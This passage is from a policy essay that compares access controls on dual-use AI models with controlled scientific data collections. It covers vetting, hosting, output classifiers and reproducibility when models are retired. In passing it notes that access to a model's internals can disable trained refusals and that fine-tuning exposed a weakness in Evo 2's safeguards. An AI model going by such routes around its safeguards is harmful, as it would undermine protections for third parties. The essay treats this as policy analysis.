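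AIKosh is closer to a public repository. It opened with more than 300 datasets and 80 models, and had several thousand datasets by the end of 2025. Contributors can leave an item open or require permission to access it, much as on Hugging Face. Its main purpose is to give Indian developers material suited to the country's languages and needs.

Counts of projects and datasets show that people want these services, but they are poor evidence of security, because a platform can support hundreds of good projects without ever facing a determined attacker. The platforms could still help small developers who cannot afford hosting. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap hosting to those who manage access properly, and a national platform already has the computers and staff. An academic team could then offer a risky biological tool through an API instead of publishing the weights.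 Foreign scientists would be harder to serve, since the NAIRR pilot is for researchers based in the United States and the Genesis Mission vets its outside partners under US security rules.

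## Where the comparison with scientific data fails

Proposals for tiered access to AI models often borrow from scientific data collections. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers let only credentialed researchers download some risky but scientifically useful models, and cite dbGaP and UK Biobank as examples to follow. They wrote in July 2025, nine months before UK Biobank's data appeared for sale. The record of such collections is relevant to AI only to the extent that a model resembles data.

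### The case for treating a model as data

A model's weights and a table of genomes are both files. Anyone who has either can copy it perfectly at almost no cost, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Science also gains when many people use the same file, because they can find errors in it and compare their results.

Biological models also resemble data because their abilities depend heavily on what they were trained on. The interviewee who told Carter and Butchello that these tools are a condensed form of their training data had some evidence for this. Evo 2 handled human viruses poorly when its developers left them out of the training data, and better after others added them back.

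Some rules already treat models as data. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies generative models trained on its controlled-access genomic data as "Data Derivatives", so the contract that covers the data also covers the weights. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) argues that a model's parameters are data, and that open-data licences suit them better than software licences.

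### Lessons that carry over

Unregistered people exported UK Biobank data through colleagues' accounts, and an approved penetration tester could just as easily share access to a restricted model. If the model is hosted, its provider can at least close the account to stop further use, whereas UK Biobank could not take back the exported records.

Contracts were also a weak defence. UK Biobank's agreement with the institutions did not prevent the sale listings, which were a "serious breach" of it. Meta's licence terms apparently did not prevent military use in China either. Contracts work best on people who want more from the other party later. A hospital that hopes for new data from UK Biobank has a reason to comply, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights may need nothing more from its developer. In either case, enforcing the terms in a foreign court is slow and uncertain.

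Old copies are at least as much of a problem for AI models as for scientific data. UK Biobank can ask institutions to delete the data they have downloaded but cannot be sure they have done so, and a developer that publishes weights has even less hope of getting them back.

These lessons would apply to almost any valuable file or account. The comparison becomes less reliable when the contents matter.

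### Whom the controls protect

UK Biobank restricts access mainly to protect its volunteers, who agreed to take part and can withdraw. The charity also lowers the risk to them by removing their names. Restrictions on a model with strong hacking abilities are meant to protect people who have no connection with its developer, such as patients at a hospital that an attacker might use the model to shut down. Those patients never consented to the risk and cannot withdraw from it, and removing names from data would not make them safer.

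Pathogen data offers the best support for the comparison. A table of mutations that help a virus escape immunity may not describe any patient, yet it could endanger everyone the virus might infect. Bloomfield and colleagues want to control such data for the same reason that developers restrict models, and they took many of their ideas from the protection of private data. Models can also threaten the people described in their training data, which is why the NIH limits sharing of generative models.

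The reply shows that some data controls do protect third parties. But the long record of controlled access comes mostly from collections that protect privacy, while Bloomfield and colleagues' data levels are still a proposal. A committee that is good at judging medical research projects may be poor at recognising a would-be bioterrorist. It can also tolerate more mistakes, because a leak of records without names may harm nobody, whereas a single misuse of a model to help create a pandemic virus could harm millions.

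### Facts and skill

Someone who steals UK Biobank's records gets facts about 500,000 people but needs statistical training to learn much from them. A general-purpose model can supply skill that its user lacks. A person who cannot program could ask a model without safeguards to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write the attack. With only a public catalogue of software flaws, that person would still have most of the work to do. Calling such a model "condensed data" is misleading, because a novice with all the training text could not use it in this way.

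The comparison with scientific data fits many biological tools better, because they require skill from the user. Carter and Butchello point out that people need technical expertise to run these tools and get meaningful results. A user who receives a protein design must still make the protein. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that biological foundation models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on controls outside the model. In this respect they are more like a dataset than a chatbot with trained refusals. The resemblance will weaken if AI agents learn to operate the tools for untrained people.

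Data may also be harder to obtain than AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that AI is becoming easier to obtain, while producing new biological data still takes money and expertise. If so, controlling a small set of dangerous laboratory results could do more good than controlling one of several models that could be trained on them.

### Checking what leaves

Staff at a secure research environment can read a table of results cell by cell before a researcher takes it out. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) argues that staff cannot check a trained model this way, because most models are too complex.

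Suppose a small model takes 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient and predicts the risk of a disease. It has 2^20 possible inputs, or just over a million. A checker who spent ten seconds on each answer would need about four months without a break. A language model accepts almost any text, so nobody could check all its answers.

Software can test some of what people cannot read. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, present a free package called SACRO-ML, which attacks a trained model before it leaves. One attack tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Another hides one detail of a record, such as a diagnosis, and tests whether the model's predictions give it away. Any useful model will allow some correct guesses about strangers too, so the software calculates a ratio:

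risk ratio = share of training records exposed / share of other records exposed

If the attack recovers the diagnosis for 12% of the people in the training data and 8% of other people, the ratio is 1.5, and any ratio above 1 counts as a leak. Because staff cannot control which new attacks people will try after a release, SACRO-ML also simulates an attacker with unusually good information.

These tests work because the tester has the original records and knows the right answers. Testers have no known answers to check against when they assess whether a model could help someone build a new weapon. Providers of hosted models instead use classifiers to check responses as users request them. This is an advantage of hosting a model over exporting its weights, but even a small error rate matters across millions of responses.

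Data keepers disagree about what to do with models trained on their data. UK LLC, which links records from long-running British population studies, lets no AI model leave its secure environment. An earlier version of its policy explains that participants' data could be embedded in the weights.

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* bases its rules for sharing a trained model on what the model can do. Researchers may share a model that produces only summary results. If it could retrieve participants' records or generate equivalent ones, sharing it counts as giving direct access to the data. Researchers must also return the model's parameters to UK Biobank, which can make them available to others.

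UK Biobank's rule is more precise, but it relies on the researcher to judge whether a model is safe, and the researcher may want to share it. UK LLC's ban is simpler to enforce, but it means a hospital elsewhere cannot try a model trained on UK LLC's data. Smith and colleagues also warn that such bans stop other scientists from reproducing results.

### Substitutes and time

If UK Biobank keeps its records secure, its volunteers are safer even if every other health database leaks. But restricting a model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help from a rival. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, several less capable models could already find the flaws that had caused the alarm.

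A leading model may still have no equal for a while, and during that time restricting it can do as much good as restricting irreplaceable data. Datasets also have partial substitutes for scientists, since a study of a common disease could often use another country's records. But the availability of other datasets doesn't change the privacy of the people in a particular one, so a data keeper can set its rules without tracking how other collections are shared. A model developer has to keep checking what its rivals offer.

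Restrictions on health data also need to last longer than restrictions on AI models. A volunteer who was 40 when UK Biobank finished recruiting in 2010 could still be alive in 2060, and their genome also reveals something about their children. A health database therefore needs protection that will outlast its current managers. A model's lead over its competitors may last only months, and defenders can use that time to repair software, so limits on the model's cybersecurity functions need regular review.

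Both sides have exceptions. The NIH reopened most of dbGaP's pooled statistics after ten years because it judged the remaining risk to be small. A model that could help design a pathogen might stay dangerous for decades if nobody found a countermeasure, but restricting it would achieve little once an equally capable open-weight model was available.

### How many users a keeper can vet

UK Biobank has about 30,000 registered researchers, most of whom work at institutions that can confirm who they are. If each check took an hour and a member of staff worked 1,800 hours a year, checking them all would take about 17 staff-years. Checking ten million users of a general-purpose model would take more than 5,500. Many of those users would have no institution to vouch for them, and few would have a project to assess. A developer therefore has to rely mainly on automatic safeguards for its public model.

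The comparison works much better for restricted tiers. Project Glasswing had about 200 organisations, and Anthropic allows each organisation with Specialized Access no more than 25 users. At that size, a company could check people and their work more closely than UK Biobank did. UK Biobank's lessons about vetting are therefore most useful for the small groups with the most dangerous access.

### The keeper's interests

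UK Biobank is a charity that holds data for research in the public interest, but a company that restricts a model usually also sells it. Refusing customers or delaying access can cost the company money, which gives it a reason to admit too many people. It could also gain by being too strict, for example by shutting out a possible competitor or a researcher whose results might embarrass it. Outsiders could mistake either decision for an ordinary safety judgement.

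After the sale listings, UK Biobank's Oversight Committee published a 55-page report on what had gone wrong, and the platform stayed closed for months. A company that earned its income from such a platform would have found it much harder to do the same. Companies sometimes accept large costs, as Anthropic did when it paused the release of new frontier models, but outsiders have few ways to make them do so.

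Public keepers of scientific data have conflicts of interest too. UK Biobank let companies that had helped pay for its genome sequencing use the data before other researchers, and it opened its platform widely before it could check exported files. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the US system because the NIH, the world's largest funder of basic research, has also run much of the oversight and delegated decisions to institutions' own committees. The NIH's data-access committees can take months to decide. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or intended to block unpopular lines of research, and they have little chance of a successful appeal.

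Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent board of experts in biology, AI, security, law and ethics to oversee dangerous pathogen data. Its rules would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Applicants would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body.

A similar arrangement could work for AI models. The company would still host the model and block misuse, but an outside body would set the conditions for access and hear appeals. This would reduce the company's conflict of interest without giving another organisation the weights. It would help less with the conflict of interest in risk ratings, because the company would still know more about its model than the outside body.

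### Checking, repeating and building on results

Openness lets scientists check a result, repeat the work behind it and build on it. A secure research environment can support all of this for data, because a second team can apply for access, run the first team's code on the same records and then ask new questions. The repetition may not be exact, since a few volunteers withdraw. UK Biobank's closure interrupted such work for months, but the records still exist.

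Hosted models are less dependable. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines which research questions researchers can answer with a closed model, which it defines as a system that takes in text and returns text through a hidden process. The table adds retraining to the cases the paper discusses.

| Scientific aim | Closed hosted model | Open-weight model |
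|---|---|---|
| Produce something others can check, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| Show that some AI system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Measure performance in a way others can repeat | Only if the exact version stays available | Yes |
| Compare two models | Only if researchers can also separate each model from the software around it | Yes |
| Study internal workings | No | Sometimes; the training data may also be necessary |
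| Retrain the model for a new purpose | Only as far as the host allows | Yes, if the licence permits it |

Hosted access works best when people can check the result without the model. If a model finds a software flaw, a maintainer can confirm it by examining the code. If it writes a proof, a mathematician can check each step without knowing which model produced it.

Claims about the model itself are harder to check. Providers can change a hosted model without telling users. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which models had to decide whether numbers were prime. For both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scores differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available.

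Scientists may also be unable to tell which part of a hosted system produced an answer, because the provider may add hidden instructions, web search or filters. Tiered access makes this worse, because two scientists with different access may get different answers from the same weights. A scientist who tested Fable 5 on biology questions would mostly have measured the older model that answered them. Papers on tiered models should therefore report the access tier as well as the model's name.

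Some studies also need information that closed models don't provide. For example, a doctor evaluating a diagnostic model would want to know the probability it assigned to each possible disease. Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't reliably provide this, because the percentage it writes may not match the probabilities it calculated.

### When providers retire models

Providers often retire commercial models before or soon after scientists publish papers that use them. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,931 uses of the 50 most common language models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. Commercial closed models accounted for 77.7% of these uses. For 42% of all uses, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Anthropic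 retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it appeared after that.

The 42% figure measures a risk rather than failed attempts to repeat a study, and other scientists could have repeated some of the work before the model disappeared. But it leaves out unannounced changes to models that kept the same name. Papers often make the problem worse by describing the model vaguely. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that only 14% of mentions of major providers' models gave an exact version. A third of the papers that used closed models already depended on one that had shut down.

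Models can disappear even faster than this. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested 15 models through a hosted service in May and June 2026, and ten were no longer available there by 17 August. The original answers survive, so others can still check the calculations, but they cannot put new questions to those models through the service. One of the ten, a version of Google's Gemma 3, has public weights, so a scientist with a suitable computer could run it elsewhere.

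Michaelov and colleagues advise scientists to use open-weight models whenever they can, and want reviewers to reject papers that use closed ones without addressing these problems. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* defends using the newest closed models, since they are often what a study is about. That defence is strong for dual-use research, because testing a weaker open model cannot show whether the most capable model can break into a browser. But an open-weight model is usually the better choice for studying how language models work in general.

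### What better hosting could offer

Some of these problems come from how companies sell models rather than from hosting itself. A provider could keep old versions available to researchers for a set number of years, or deposit the weights with a trusted archive that would run them on request. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States already hosts open-weight models and lets researchers examine their internal workings for free. A company could offer something similar for a closed model in a secure research environment. For a dual-use model, only closely vetted researchers should have such access, because someone who can alter a model's internal workings may be able to disable its trained refusals.

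Building on a model is harder to support. Some hosts let users fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, and this is enough for many ordinary projects. But Bloomfield's colleagues found the weakness in Evo 2's safeguards by training the model on human viruses, and a host that screened training data for dangerous material would probably have blocked the experiment. Safety researchers would need a way to get permission for such experiments, ideally from someone other than the company whose safeguards they were testing.

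Open weights do not help every scientist. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines what would make AI a shared public resource. According to its forewords, people without the necessary data, computers and expertise may be unable to use a model even if it has an open licence. They would gain more from a hosting service that kept old versions available than from a free download.
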